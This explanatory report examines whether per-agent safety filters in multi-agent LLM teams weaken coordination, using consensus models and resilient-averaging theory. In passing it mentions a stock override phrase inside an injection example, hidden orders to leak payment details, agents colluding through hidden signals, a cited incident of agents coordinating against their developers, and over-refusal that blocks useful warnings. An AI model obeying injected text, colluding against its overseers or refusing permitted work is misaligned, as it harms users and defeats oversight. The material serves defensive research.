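# Does safety filtering by individual AI agents weaken collective coordination, and how can the trade-off be measured?

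## How agents exchange messages and where a safety filter acts

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, called agents, that work on a task by sending one another messages. Each agent receives messages, decides what to do, and then either writes its own messages or takes an action, such as placing an order. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to read and write ordinary language.

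Developers train such models to refuse dangerous requests and often add further checks around the model. A safety filter is any rule or learned behavior by which an agent refuses, screens, discards or withholds a message on grounds of safety. Each filter works inside one agent, and its designers normally test whether that agent refuses and helps when it should. The effect on a team can be different. Ten agents that each behave prudently may still fail to pass on a fact the job depends on, or they may avoid a mistake that ten trusting agents would have made together.

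### A team of four agents

In an invented example, a team of four agents looks after a public swimming pool. Finder looks up facts, such as the volume of water and the dose on the product label. Planner turns the facts into a schedule of purchases and treatments. Checker compares the plan with the facts and the safety rules. Actor orders the chemicals and sets the dosing pump. The work is routine and legal, but the messages often mention chlorine, acid and toxic gas, so a filter that reacts to wording could flag many of them.

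A team's communication graph has a dot for each agent and an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can send messages to the second. In the pool team, Finder and Planner write to each other, Planner and Checker write to each other, and Checker writes to Actor. Finder has no arrow to Checker or Actor, so a fact it finds can reach the pump only if Planner and Checker both pass it along.

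Real agents often exchange such messages under a common standard, A2A (Agent2Agent). The Agentic AI Foundation lists four objects in the standard: a card that states who an agent is and what it can do, a task with an identifier and a state, a message, and an artifact, which is whatever the task produced. Agents can't see each other's inner workings, so Planner would get Finder's card and the states a task passes through, but not Finder's tools, memory or internal plan. If a filter inside Finder removes a sentence from a message before sending it, Planner has no way to notice.

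Functional connectivity, the extent to which agents' messages change what other agents believe or do, can therefore be much lower than the graph alone suggests. If Checker deletes every message from Planner that contains the word "acid", the arrow between them stays in the graph, and any score computed from the arrows stays the same. A common score of this kind is algebraic connectivity, which falls to zero when a graph splits.

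### How an agent updates its view

Suppose three of the agents must agree on how many kilograms of chlorine granules to order. Finder starts at 10, Planner at 20 and Checker at 50. The DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, is the simplest account of how their figures change. In every round, each agent replaces its figure with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' figures. The weights represent trust, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

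Let Finder put half its weight on itself and half on Planner. Let Checker do the same. Planner, who hears from both, keeps half for itself and gives a quarter to each of the others. The first round then goes as follows:

- Finder moves to ½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15.
- Planner moves to ¼ × 10 + ½ × 20 + ¼ × 50 = 25.
- Checker moves to ½ × 20 + ½ × 50 = 35.

| Round | Finder | Planner | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
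| Start | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 25 | 27.5 |

The gap between Finder and Checker halves each time, and all three close in on 25. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, state the rule for a network of any size. In symbols it amounts to

$$x_k(t+1) = \sum_{j} w_{kj}\, x_j(t),$$

where $x_k(t)$ is the view of agent $k$ after round $t$, $w_{kj}$ is the trust that $k$ places in agent $j$, and the sum runs over all the agents that $k$ hears from (here including itself). Two conditions together guarantee consensus, the state in which all agents hold the same value. A path of arrows must lead from every agent to every other, and at least one agent must keep some weight on its own view. The common value is then a weighted average of the starting views, in which central agents count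 for more. Planner counts twice as much as either of the others here, which is why the team lands on 25 and not on the plain average of about 26.7. The speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, a number between 0 and 1 that is generally smaller when the graph has more links. For the pool team it is ½, hence the halving.

Language models partly behave like this. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, gave each GPT-3.5 agent a random number between 0 and 100 and told the agents to converge, without suggesting a method. The agents mostly averaged, and the final value was usually near the mean of the starting numbers. In one exception, an agent wrongly concluded that all the others were moving to 81 and moved there itself, and the others then followed.

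Yazici and colleagues ran a harder test, in which 20 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash debated topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds while a separate model scored each message for or against. Disagreement shrank exponentially, at close to the rate the eigenvalue predicts, and faster on graphs with more links. But the averaging rule predicted the agents' final camp ("for", "neutral" or "against") correctly only 32% of the time, no better than guessing, because the agents drifted towards leanings already present in the language model. So the rule gives a fair estimate of how much a team slows down when a filter removes links, but it predicts the team's answer poorly.

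### Four places where a filter can act

An agent can refuse a request from a peer. For example, Planner asks Finder which pool chemicals react dangerously with each other, and Finder declines. Google Cloud documents a "rejected" status in A2A for when an agent decides not to perform a task, either at the outset or after starting. The status is final, so Planner must rephrase the request as a new task, ask another agent or go without. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) describes refusal as an all-or-nothing gate on the whole action, which fits the protocol fairly well.

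Screening acts on incoming messages. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) built a screen for an assistant that books travel, looks for housing or buys insurance by talking to outside agents. A language model first converts each incoming message into a fixed form with fields such as price per night and star rating. The form has no field for flattery, urgency or hidden commands. An ordinary program then checks every field, removes anything the form does not allow, and replaces names with labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as "hotel_3". In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose looser "personal firewalls", in which an isolated language model also judges whether the sender has the authority to make a claim. They point out that this would delay every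 message, including the ones it lets through.

Withholding filters what an agent sends to others. Finder might sensibly keep the pool's bank details from the supplier's agent, but it would be wrong to strip the hazard warnings from a data sheet before sending it to Planner. Abdelnabi and colleagues paired their screen with a second filter that blurs private data before the assistant reads it, so that a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area". In the travel tests with GPT-5, the two filters together cut successful attempts to extract private data from 88.5% to 7.8%, while the share of required sub-goals that the plans covered fell only from 96.6% to 95.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, coverage fell by about four points. These are good results, but one assistant dealing with one outside agent is much simpler than a team that has to agree.

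Lastly, an agent can discard outlying values, whatever their content. Under a trimming rule, it drops the most extreme of its neighbours' values and averages the rest. The rule comes from work on Byzantine agents, which may send arbitrary or deceptive messages. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that wrapping language-model agents in such filters improved agreement, by an amount that depended on the graph. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) describes a variant for written answers, in which each agent scores its neighbours' responses, drops a fixed number of the worst, and revises its own answer using the rest.

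In the pool team, one such step can change the team's answer or prevent agreement. Suppose Planner discards Checker's 50 as too far from its own 20 and shares out the freed weight in proportion, a third to Finder and two thirds to itself. Checker still uses Planner's figure, so the team still agrees, but on 16 instead of 25. If Checker also discards Planner's figure, Checker stays at 50 permanently while Finder and Planner settle on 16.

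### False blocks and missed harms

Whether Planner was right to discard the 50 depends on something the averaging rule leaves out, namely which figure was correct. If Checker had copied the number from a doctored web page, the filter saved the swimmers from a heavy overdose of chlorine. If Checker alone had read the label properly, the filter threw away the only good information in the team. Every filter can go wrong in both directions:

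| | The filter stops the message | The filter lets the message through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless and useful message** | False block: "Store the acid away from the chlorine, or toxic gas may form" never reaches Actor | Correct pass: the warning arrives |
| **Harmful message** | Correct block: a hidden order to send the pool's card details to a stranger goes no further | Missed harm: Actor sends the card details |

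Tests of single models already use these cells under other names. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, uses one automated judge to separate over-refusal from justified refusal and another to look for unsafe actions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) analyses both errors together across many models, because a model can easily improve its score on either one alone by refusing everything or nothing.

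A filter that blocks more harmful messages also tends to block more harmless ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), two small open models withstood more than 90% of attacks after safety training, but their rejection rates on harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20%. How much this harms a team depends on the messages its agents send. If the pool agents send 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmless but alarming and 10 are harmful, a filter with rates of 20% and 90% would block 20 useful messages and 9 harmful ones, and let 1 harmful one through. The same filter would block almost no harmless messages in a team that edits poetry. These estimates apply rates for user prompts to messages between agents, for which the rates may differ.

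### Connection, agreement and success

Connection means that messages can get through and have an effect. Consensus means that all agents, or a stated share of them, hold the same value, whether or not it is correct. Coordination means that the agents' choices fit together so that the joint task succeeds. Experiments have shown that one does not always lead to the next, although people often speak as if it does.

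Agents that can exchange messages may still never agree. Chen and colleagues saw pairs of agents keep swapping numbers because each adopted the other's last number every round. The second condition of the DeGroot model excludes this case, in which neither agent gives any weight to its own view. Chugh and colleagues had agents book a group meeting between a professor and several teaching assistants. With seven assistants and a professor's agent on Claude Opus 4.8, all ten runs failed when that agent kept each conversation in a separate memory, because it could not combine the replies. With one shared memory, nine runs in ten succeeded. The links between agents were the same in both cases, and only the professor's agent's ability to use the messages changed. Chugh and colleagues remark that protocols such as A2A provide connectivity but not satisfactory outcomes.

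Agents can also agree on an answer that is invalid or wrong. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents settle on one number and counted a consensus as valid only if an honest agent had proposed that number at the start. By this standard, the pool team's 25 kg would be invalid because no agent started with it. Even a valid consensus can be wrong. If the label calls for 10 kg, a team that agrees on Checker's 50 kg will ruin the water.

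Some tasks require agents to differ. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could message only their neighbours. In one task they had to agree on a single value, and in another they had to sort themselves into groups so that no two neighbours shared a group, as when a team divides up roles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every instance of the first task and 58% of the second. Newer models may well have narrowed that gap, but a test of consensus alone would not have revealed it.

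Agents can sometimes perform about as well when some of their messages are lost. In the simulated game in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), language-model defenders guard a perimeter against intruders, and random message loss changed no team's breach rate by more than 2 percentage points. A group can also coordinate well towards the wrong goal. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) cites the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents formed their own communication networks and worked together towards a goal that conflicted with their developers' intentions.

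These distinctions lead to four views of safety filtering. The first is that filtering by each agent fragments the group, because each useful message it blocks closes a route for facts and corrections. The second is that filtering makes reliable agreement possible, because without it one faulty or hostile agent can sway the others or prevent them from ever agreeing. The third is that only crude filtering harms coordination, because a filter that narrows or rewrites a message can remove the danger and keep the useful part. The fourth is that less coordination can itself be beneficial, because agents that influence one another less are also less likely to spread an error or join in a harmful plan.

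## The argument that filtering by each agent breaks up the group

The first view starts from the uneven consequences of an agent's mistakes. When Checker screens a message, it can judge the risk of acting on it but can't see how much the other agents need the contents. If it lets a harmful order through, the failure shows up in its own record, and its developers will probably tighten its instructions. Blocking a useful warning hardly affects its record, because refusing looks prudent and nobody may ever find out what the warning would have prevented. The harm falls on Actor, which needed the warning. Every agent has the same incentive, so all of them tend to block more than the team would want. The communication graph keeps the same arrows, but fewer of them carry useful information, and past some point the group splits into parts that no longer influence one another.

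### The cost that falls on others

Let $p$ be the chance that a message is harmful, $H$ the loss from a missed harm and $c$ the loss from a false block. Letting the message through costs $pH$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-p)c$, so blocking is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+H}.$$

Suppose Checker's developers deduct 100 points from its score for a missed harm and 1 point for a false block. Checker then scores best by blocking any message with more than a 1 in 101 chance (about 1%) of being harmful. If the rest of the team also loses 9 points from each false block, through delay and lost information, the team as a whole does best when Checker blocks only messages with more than a 10 in 110 chance (about 9%) of being harmful. Checker therefore blocks every message with a risk between 1% and 9%, though the team would be better off receiving them.

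If developers test Checker alone and weigh its two kinds of error as in the example, they will build the same behavior into it, so Checker doesn't need to calculate any of this itself.

The gap closes, however, if the harm from missed messages also spreads. Suppose the team loses 1,000 points in total when a harmful message gets past Checker, because Actor obeys it or passes it on. The team's break-even chance then drops back to 10 in 1,010, and Checker's caution is exactly right. So the argument works only where the loss from a false block grows by a larger factor, from agent to team, than the loss from a missed harm. That is plausible for a pool team that handles hazard warnings all day and rarely meets an attacker, but much less so for agents that read email from strangers.

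In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) give a game-theoretic reason why constant suspicion may be an unworkable defense against hidden attackers. If an agent can't tell a secretly hostile teammate from an honest one, its best response may be to stop cooperating with all of them. Once every agent has stopped, none of them gains by starting again alone. This is a narrower claim than saying that filters in general destroy cooperation.

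### Ten handoffs in a row

The damage is easiest to calculate when a job has only one route. In an invented chain of ten handoffs, each with a filter that wrongly blocks 5% of harmless messages, the share of harmless jobs that reach the end is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Four jobs in ten fail, although each filter passes 95% of harmless messages when its designers test it alone. For 90% of the jobs to succeed, every filter would have to block only about 1% of harmless messages.

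This calculation assumes that the filters err independently and that no sender retries. If each sender can retry once and the filter's errors are random, a handoff fails only 0.25% of the time and about 97.5% of the jobs get through. But if the filter reacts to a word the job requires, the retry fails too.

Handoffs also lose information without any filter. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recount an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The model correctly answered about 96% of factual questions about the articles at first, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. That is a loss of roughly 6% per rewrite, slightly more than the invented filter causes. Newer models probably lose less, but if a team finishes only 60% of its jobs, ordinary paraphrasing may still cause part of the shortfall. Measuring that part requires running the same team without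 filters.

Some safety measures let every message through but degrade its content. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a test on ChatDev, a team of language-model agents that writes software together. The defense paraphrased each message to destroy any hidden signals that colluding agents might have planted. Without the defense, 15 of 50 attempts at writing small programs passed. With it, 4 passed under one paraphrasing method and 3 under another, and outright failures rose from 16 to 30 or more. The team attempted each of five programs only ten times, and two programs account for most of the damage, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Still, every message reached its recipient, so the result fits the claim that agents can stay connected while their messages stop carrying what the team needs.

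### When a network splits

Most networks have more than one route between agents, so a message can often get around a block. A random graph helps show how much blocking a network can withstand. In a random graph of 100 agents where each pair is linked independently with probability 0.10, each agent has about ten neighbors. Mathematicians know quite precisely when such a graph stays connected.

The last obstacle to full connection is usually an agent with no links. With $n$ agents and link probability $p$, the expected number of such agents is roughly $n e^{-np}$, which drops below 1 once $p$ exceeds $\ln(n)/n$. Yazici and colleagues used this threshold to choose how densely to link their 20 agents. For 100 agents, the threshold is about 0.046. If filters permanently cut a random share $b$ of the links, the remaining link probability is $0.10(1-b)$, which falls below 0.046 when $b$ passes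 about 54%.

The group doesn't break in half at that point. Single agents drop off first, and a large cluster survives until the average agent has only about one link left, which happens when filters have cut 90% of them. The approximate figures for the invented network are as follows:

| Links that filters cut for good | Average links left per agent | Chance that all 100 agents remain connected | Agents in the largest cluster |
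|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | Over 99% | 100 |
| 40% | 5.9 | 80% | 99 or 100 |
| 54% | 4.6 | 40% | 99 |
| 70% | 3.0 | Under 1% | 94 |
| 80% | 2.0 | Practically zero | 79 |
| 90% | 1.0 | Practically zero | No dominant cluster |

On these figures, a well-linked group should survive a great deal of random filtering. Even the safety-trained models mentioned earlier, which rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic, are far below 54%. But ten links per agent is a generous assumption. The pool team has only three links among four agents, and losing any one link splits the team.

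A group can also keep coordinating after a steep fall in message traffic. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes a distributed search task in which a gate on communication cut messages from about 1,553 to 17, while the success rate rose from 62% to 76%. Searches took about 11% longer. The gate was not a safety filter, so the result isn't evidence that safety filters help. But it does show that a team can lose 99% of its messages without losing the information it needs, so the number of blocked messages is a poor measure of fragmentation.

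### Passing and lasting blocks

The 54% threshold applies to links that filters cut permanently. If a filter blocks only some messages, the link still works part of the time, which is often enough for a group that keeps exchanging views.

The pool team can illustrate this. Suppose that in odd rounds only Finder and Planner can reach each other, and in even rounds only Planner and Checker can. An agent that misses a message puts the freed weight on its own figure. The team is never fully connected at any moment, yet the figures for the chlorine order still converge:

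| Round | Finder | Planner | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 (Finder–Planner open) | 15 | 17.5 | 50 |
| 2 (Planner–Checker open) | 15 | 25.6 | 33.8 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| 6 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 26.3 |

All three are heading for 25, the same value as before, so the blocks only slow them down. After six rounds they are within about 3.4 kg of one another. The team without blocks gets that close between its third and fourth rounds.

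Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, proved the general result behind this. In their model, agents move at the same speed in a plane, and each keeps turning towards the average direction of itself and its neighbors. The graph changes as the agents move and their neighbors change. In simulations, all the agents ended up moving the same way without central control, and the paper proves a condition under which this must happen. The agents are "linked together" across a stretch of time, a phrase that *Converging to a Desired Orientation in a Flock of Agents* (2020) also uses, if all the links that worked at any moment during it combine into a connected graph. If such stretches follow one another without end, and none is longer than some fixed limit, all the agents converge on one direction.

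An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so averaging can't widen the gap between the highest and lowest figures in the group. Each agent also keeps some weight on its own figure, so any influence it has received from others carries over to the next round. After enough stretches, every agent's figure contains some share of every other agent's. As long as the weights don't become vanishingly small, the gap has by then shrunk by at least some fixed fraction, and it approaches zero as the process repeats.

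Without this property, agreement can fail for the reason given in the fragmentation argument. *On finite-time and fixed-time consensus algorithms for dynamic networks* (2018) notes that if a network stays in one disconnected arrangement, each part may settle on its own value. It also gives an example of a network that reaches agreement even though it is disconnected at every moment. This works because the network keeps switching among arrangements that together connect all the agents within each period of ten time units.

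Filters often block messages in only one direction, so the condition for agreement is slightly different. Thunberg and Hu (2013), in *Convergence Tools for Consensus in Multi-Agent Systems with Switching Topologies*, proved that agreement follows if, within every window of a fixed length, the combined graph contains at least one agent from which paths lead to all the others. Suppose Checker permanently blocks Planner's messages while Planner still reads Checker's. Checker is then the only agent from which paths lead to everyone, and the whole team ends up at Checker's 50 kg. With a lasting one-way block like this, the team still agrees, but the agent doing the blocking determines the decision, which may be worse than a split that somebody notices.

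The test is simpler when blocks are random. *Sensor Networks with Random Links* (2007) proves, for a standard averaging rule, that agreement is practically certain if and only if the average graph is connected. Each link in that graph is weighted by how often it works, so a link that works 5% of the time still counts, and only one that never works disappears. The delay can also be small. In the pool team, the gap normally halves in each round. If every message has an independent 5% chance of a false block, the expected gap takes about 1.08 rounds to halve, and with a 50% chance it takes about 2.4. The same 5% rate that makes four jobs in ten fail in a chain without retries barely slows a group that keeps exchanging messages. However, the delay becomes a failure if the pump must start before the team has agreed.

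Waiting doesn't help when a block is tied to a topic or a sender. If Planner and Checker block each other in every round, the team stays split however long it talks, as it did when the two discarded each other's figures. A filter that tightens over time can have a similar effect. *Consensus over Random Graph Processes* (2011) shows that, for one class of networks whose links become less and less likely to work, agreement is guaranteed only if the links' probabilities of working add up to infinity. If a filter becomes stricter after every alert, and its chance of letting a message through runs ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the sum grows without limit and the agents still agree eventually. If the chance runs ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the sum is only 1, so a link opens about once on average in the entire run, and the group may never agree.

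These theorems guarantee agreement if the links between agents keep coming back, but whether they come back depends on the filter. *Multi-agent coordination using nearest neighbor rules* points out that the approach of Jadbabaie and colleagues ignores how the links depend on the agents' own positions. Filters create this kind of dependence, because what an agent blocks depends on what its neighbors write, which in turn depends on their views. An agent that discards outlying figures cuts its links where the disagreement is greatest. In an eight-agent example in the next section, a trimming rule prevents agreement.

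### When every agent runs the same filter

The chain and the random graph both assume that one agent's false blocks are independent of another's. This assumption is doubtful for agents built on the same language model. They have the same safety training, so wording that triggers a refusal in one will probably trigger it in the others.

The closest evidence concerns opinions, not safety filters. Yazici and colleagues observed agents drifting towards built-in leanings even when a large majority started on the other side. Agents that began in favor of bitcoin often switched, while groups that began against it tended to stay there. On veganism, the shared leaning was in favor. Agents very likely share learned caution in the same way, although different instructions, different conversation histories and randomness in text generation should make their refusals differ somewhat.

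Shared errors let more jobs through a chain of filters. If all ten filters block exactly the same 5% of messages, any message that passes the first also passes the other nine, so 95% of the jobs get through instead of the 60% expected with independent errors. When routes run side by side, shared errors make it more likely that every route is blocked. Suppose a hazard warning can reach Actor by three separate routes, each with one filter that has a 5% false-block rate. Independent filters all block the warning about once in 8,000 cases. Identical filters do so once in 20, the same rate as a single filter, so the extra routes give no protection against false blocks.

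Mixing agents built on different models makes parallel routes more reliable, but a job handled by many agents in turn must then pass many different safety filters.

Correlation between agents' filters matters most for the network threshold. If 5% of harmless messages in the network of 100 agents concern reactions between pool chemicals, and every agent refuses to discuss them, the overall false-block rate is 5%. That is a tenth of the rate that would threaten the network on the earlier calculation, but on this topic the filters cut every link and leave 100 isolated agents. The agents can agree on everything else but never pool what they know about the chemicals. Shared distrust of one sender has a similar effect. If each of an agent's ten neighbors independently blocks it permanently with probability ½, the agent loses all ten in about 1 in 1,000 cases, whereas a shared rule against that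 agent cuts it off at once.

Sensor networks face a milder version of this problem, because radio interference can knock out many links at once. *Distributed Consensus Algorithms in Sensor Networks* (2007) includes such failures in its model. The sensors still come as close as desired to the correct average, because the model assumes that failures in one round are independent of failures in the next. A filter shared by all the agents violates that assumption, since it blocks the same content at every link in every round.

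The argument is therefore most convincing for a group that stays connected overall but can't discuss particular subjects. This requires only that the agents' shared model treat a subject that matters to the task as dangerous, as it might treat chlorine and acid for the pool team. The average false-block rate, the figure designers are most likely to have, can be low even when the team can't discuss something essential.

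### Who holds the view

Few researchers defend the argument in full. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues come closest to stating its general premise. They define multi-agent security, the field they want to establish, partly as the study of trade-offs between security, performance and coordination. They also stress that agents that are individually safe can form an unsafe group. The fragmentation argument is a similar claim about helpfulness, that agents that are individually helpful can form an unhelpful group.

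Their position is moderate, however. They propose to examine the trade-offs "where they arise", and most of their agenda concerns attacks that spread through groups with too little protection. They also suggest that designers can make the trade-offs less severe by controlling what information each agent receives and what actions it can take. Their evidence includes an experiment on the security tax, the loss of useful collaboration caused by defenses against harmful messages, in which the size of the loss depended on the defense.

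The strongest claim comes from the forensic psychiatrist Fukui (2026). *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* argues that alignment, the training and instructions meant to make a model's behavior conform to its designers' values, "systematically generates collective behavioral disorders". Iatrogenesis is the medical term for harm that a treatment causes, and Fukui sees the harm to the group as part of how alignment works, not an occasional side effect. Fukui also suggests that groups built on a single model may be especially vulnerable, which fits the worry about shared filters, but does not conclude that developers should abandon alignment. The simulations behind the claim, described in a later section, support fragmentation only indirectly. They measure "pathology" largely by counting keywords and private remarks, and do not test whether a group can finish a joint task. In a companion study by Fukui,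 adding more agents with safety instructions lowered the pathology score in English but raised it in Japanese, so even on this measure the harm is not a general rule.

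## The argument that filtering makes reliable agreement possible

Any single agent can take over a team whose members accept every message. Suppose Checker has copied its 50 kg of chlorine from a doctored web page and never revises it. Finder and Planner go on averaging with the same weights as before:

| Round | Finder | Planner | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
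| 2 | 20 | 28.8 | 50 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 31.9 | 50 |
| 10 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 50 |
| 20 | 48.3 | 48.8 | 50 |

The team can settle only at 50, as under a lasting one-way block. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes this as a general weakness of averaging. One agent can bring all the others to any value it chooses by repeating that value. The agent needn't be hostile, since a crashed program that keeps resending its last message has the same effect. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (Zhang and Sundaram, 2011) calls this power a double-edged sword, because it spreads an expert's knowledge as easily as a saboteur's lies.

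On the second view, a team that filters nothing has no reliable agreement for filtering to weaken. Control theorists have made the best case for this view, because they have proved what a simple filter can guarantee. They have also proved what trade-off comes with that guarantee.

### What a Byzantine agent can do

A Byzantine agent can send arbitrary values, including different ones to different neighbors. For example, it could keep Finder and Planner from agreeing by sending 10 to Finder and 50 to Planner in the same round. LeBlanc and colleagues use "malicious" for an agent that can also send any value but must send the same one to everyone, which *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) describes as a special, weaker case of a Byzantine agent. The type a team faces depends on how its agents communicate. Everyone reads the same text on a shared message board, whereas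 private messages let an agent tell each teammate something different.

Anand and Pappas recount the classical limits on how many Byzantine agents any method can tolerate. If every agent hears every other, guaranteeing agreement despite $B$ Byzantine agents requires a team of at least $3B+1$. On other graphs, $B$ must also be less than half the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. The pool team's agents sit in a line, so removing one can split the network, and no method could guarantee agreement there with even one Byzantine agent.

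Methods that work right up to these limits require heavy computation, and each agent generally needs a map of the whole network. LeBlanc and colleagues wanted a rule that an agent could follow knowing only its neighbors' current values and a limit, $F$, on how many of those neighbors might be lying.

### The trimming rule, step by step

Their rule is W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. In every round, each honest agent does the following:

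1. It collects its neighbors' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values higher than its own, it discards the $F$ highest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
3. Among the values lower than its own, it discards the $F$ lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
4. It replaces its own value with a weighted average of that value and whatever is left.

In an invented example, a Planner in a larger pool team holds 20 and hears 12, 18, 22, 26 and 50 from five neighbors. It allows for one liar, so $F=1$. Three values are higher than 20, and Planner discards the highest, 50. Two are lower, and it discards the lowest, 12. With equal weights, its new figure is

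$$\frac{20+18+22+26}{4} = 21.5.$$

Without the filter, the average would be about 24.7. If the fifth neighbor sends 5,000 instead of 50, plain averaging takes Planner to about 850, while the trimmed average stays at 21.5. If the neighbor sends 24, that value survives, Planner discards an honest 26 in its place, and the result is 21. A Byzantine agent can therefore still have some influence, but only if its false values stay close to the honest ones.

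Trimming limits how far a lying neighbor can move Planner's value. Suppose exactly one neighbor is lying, and its value is above Planner's own and survives the trim. Planner must then have discarded a value at least as high from an honest neighbor, so the lie is no higher than a value some honest agent holds. The same reasoning applies to low values and to any $F$, provided no honest agent has more than $F$ lying neighbors. Every value an honest agent averages therefore lies within the range of honest values, so that range can never widen on any graph.

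LeBlanc and colleagues call this the safety condition, but it is a modest guarantee. They simulated 14 agents, of which the one with the most links was malicious. Under plain averaging, that agent drove the others outside the range of their starting values and prevented them from agreeing. Under W-MSR it could do neither, but it could still have steered the group to any point inside the range by picking a value and holding it. If honest estimates of the chlorine order run from 10 kg to 50 kg, the rule prevents an order for 5,000 kg but still allows one for 50 kg.

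### When the rule guarantees agreement

Honest agents can stay in range without agreeing. To agree, those with the highest values and those with the lowest must keep receiving values from outside their own groups that are not trimmed. A network property called robustness ensures this. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbors outside that group.

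To see why this works, suppose the agents with the highest values form one group and those with the lowest form another. If an agent in the top group has $F+1$ neighbors outside the group, all with lower values, it can discard only $F$ of those values. At least one remains and lowers the agent's own value. The top group then shrinks, and the argument repeats until the two groups can no longer stay separate. If up to $F$ of the outside neighbors may be lying, the agent needs $2F+1$ of them so that at least $F+1$ are honest.

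LeBlanc and colleagues turn this into exact conditions:

| Agents that misbehave | W-MSR guarantees agreement among honest agents |
|---|---|
| At most $F$ among any honest agent's neighbors, malicious or Byzantine | If the whole network is $(2F+1)$-robust |
| At most $F$ among any honest agent's neighbors, Byzantine | If and only if the honest agents' own network is $(F+1)$-robust |
| At most $F$ in the whole network, malicious | If and only if the whole network is $(F+1,F+1)$-robust |

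The last row has a double number because an agent with many outside neighbors doesn't help if it is malicious. For any two separate groups, either every agent in one of them must have $F+1$ neighbors outside it, or at least $F+1$ agents across both groups must have that many outside their own group. There are then too few malicious agents to account for all the well-connected ones. *Resilient Randomized Quantized Consensus* (2017) proves that the same condition is necessary and sufficient for agents that hold whole numbers and round at random, which is closer to what language-model agents do when they have to agree on an integer.

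LeBlanc and colleagues show that honest agents can still agree if the network is this robust only at moments that recur within some fixed interval. In a second run of the 14-agent simulation, they removed about half the links in nine steps out of ten, and the honest agents still agreed, but more slowly. Their finding extends the earlier result about temporary blocks to groups that contain a liar.

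These conditions are hard for a small team to meet. A network of $n$ agents can be at most $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust, a maximum it reaches when every agent is linked to every other, so a $(2F+1)$-robust network needs at least $4F+1$ agents. Each agent also needs at least $2F+1$ neighbors. Guarding against one liar this way takes five fully linked agents, and guarding against two takes nine.

Even if every agent were honest, the rule would prevent the original pool team from agreeing. If $F=1$, Finder at 10 discards Planner's 20 because it is the only higher value Finder receives. Checker at 50 discards the same 20 because it is the only lower value Checker receives. Planner discards both neighbors' figures, one as lower and one as higher. The three stay at 10, 20 and 50 forever. Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs*, warn that teams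 of robots can fail to agree in this way, even with no uncooperative member, if the robots have too few neighbors.

### Eight agents that never agree

A well-connected network can also fail, as the next example shows, so the pool team's thin network may not explain its failure.

Suppose eight honest agents are split into two groups of four. Each agent is linked to everyone else in its own group and to one partner in the other group. The first group starts at 0 and the second at 1.

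With plain averaging and equal weights, an agent in the first group averages four zeros (its own and three neighbors') with a single 1, and moves to 0.2. Its partner moves to 0.8. The next round brings them to 0.32 and 0.68, and the gap keeps shrinking by two fifths per round as all eight converge to 0.5.

Now suppose every agent follows W-MSR with $F=1$. An agent in the first group receives 0, 0, 0 and 1. The 1 is the only value above its own, so the agent discards it and averages the zeros. Its partner in the second group receives 1, 1, 1 and 0, and discards the 0. No agent's value changes in this round or any later one. To guard against a lying agent, each agent has discarded its only information about the other group, even though no agent is lying.

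The usual measures of connection don't predict this. Splitting the network would require removing four agents, and its algebraic connectivity is 2, compared with about 0.59 for a ring of eight agents, where plain averaging also works. But each agent has only one neighbor outside its own group, so the network is only 1-robust. Agreement under $F=1$ requires a 2-robust network, even with no liars present.

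Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, give this construction for any even number of agents. It is a special case of a proposition that Zhang and Sundaram proved a year earlier. For $n$ agents and a given $F$, splitting the network requires removing about $n/2+F-1$ agents. W-MSR still fails, because each agent in one half has exactly $F$ neighbors in the other half, the same number it will discard. Adding agents makes such a network harder to split by the usual measure but does not stop W-MSR from failing.

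The groups also stay apart when they don't start out unanimous, as long as every value in one group is below every value in the other, because the value from each agent's outside neighbor is still the most extreme one it receives. Two departments would be in this position if each settled its own view before they discussed it with each other.

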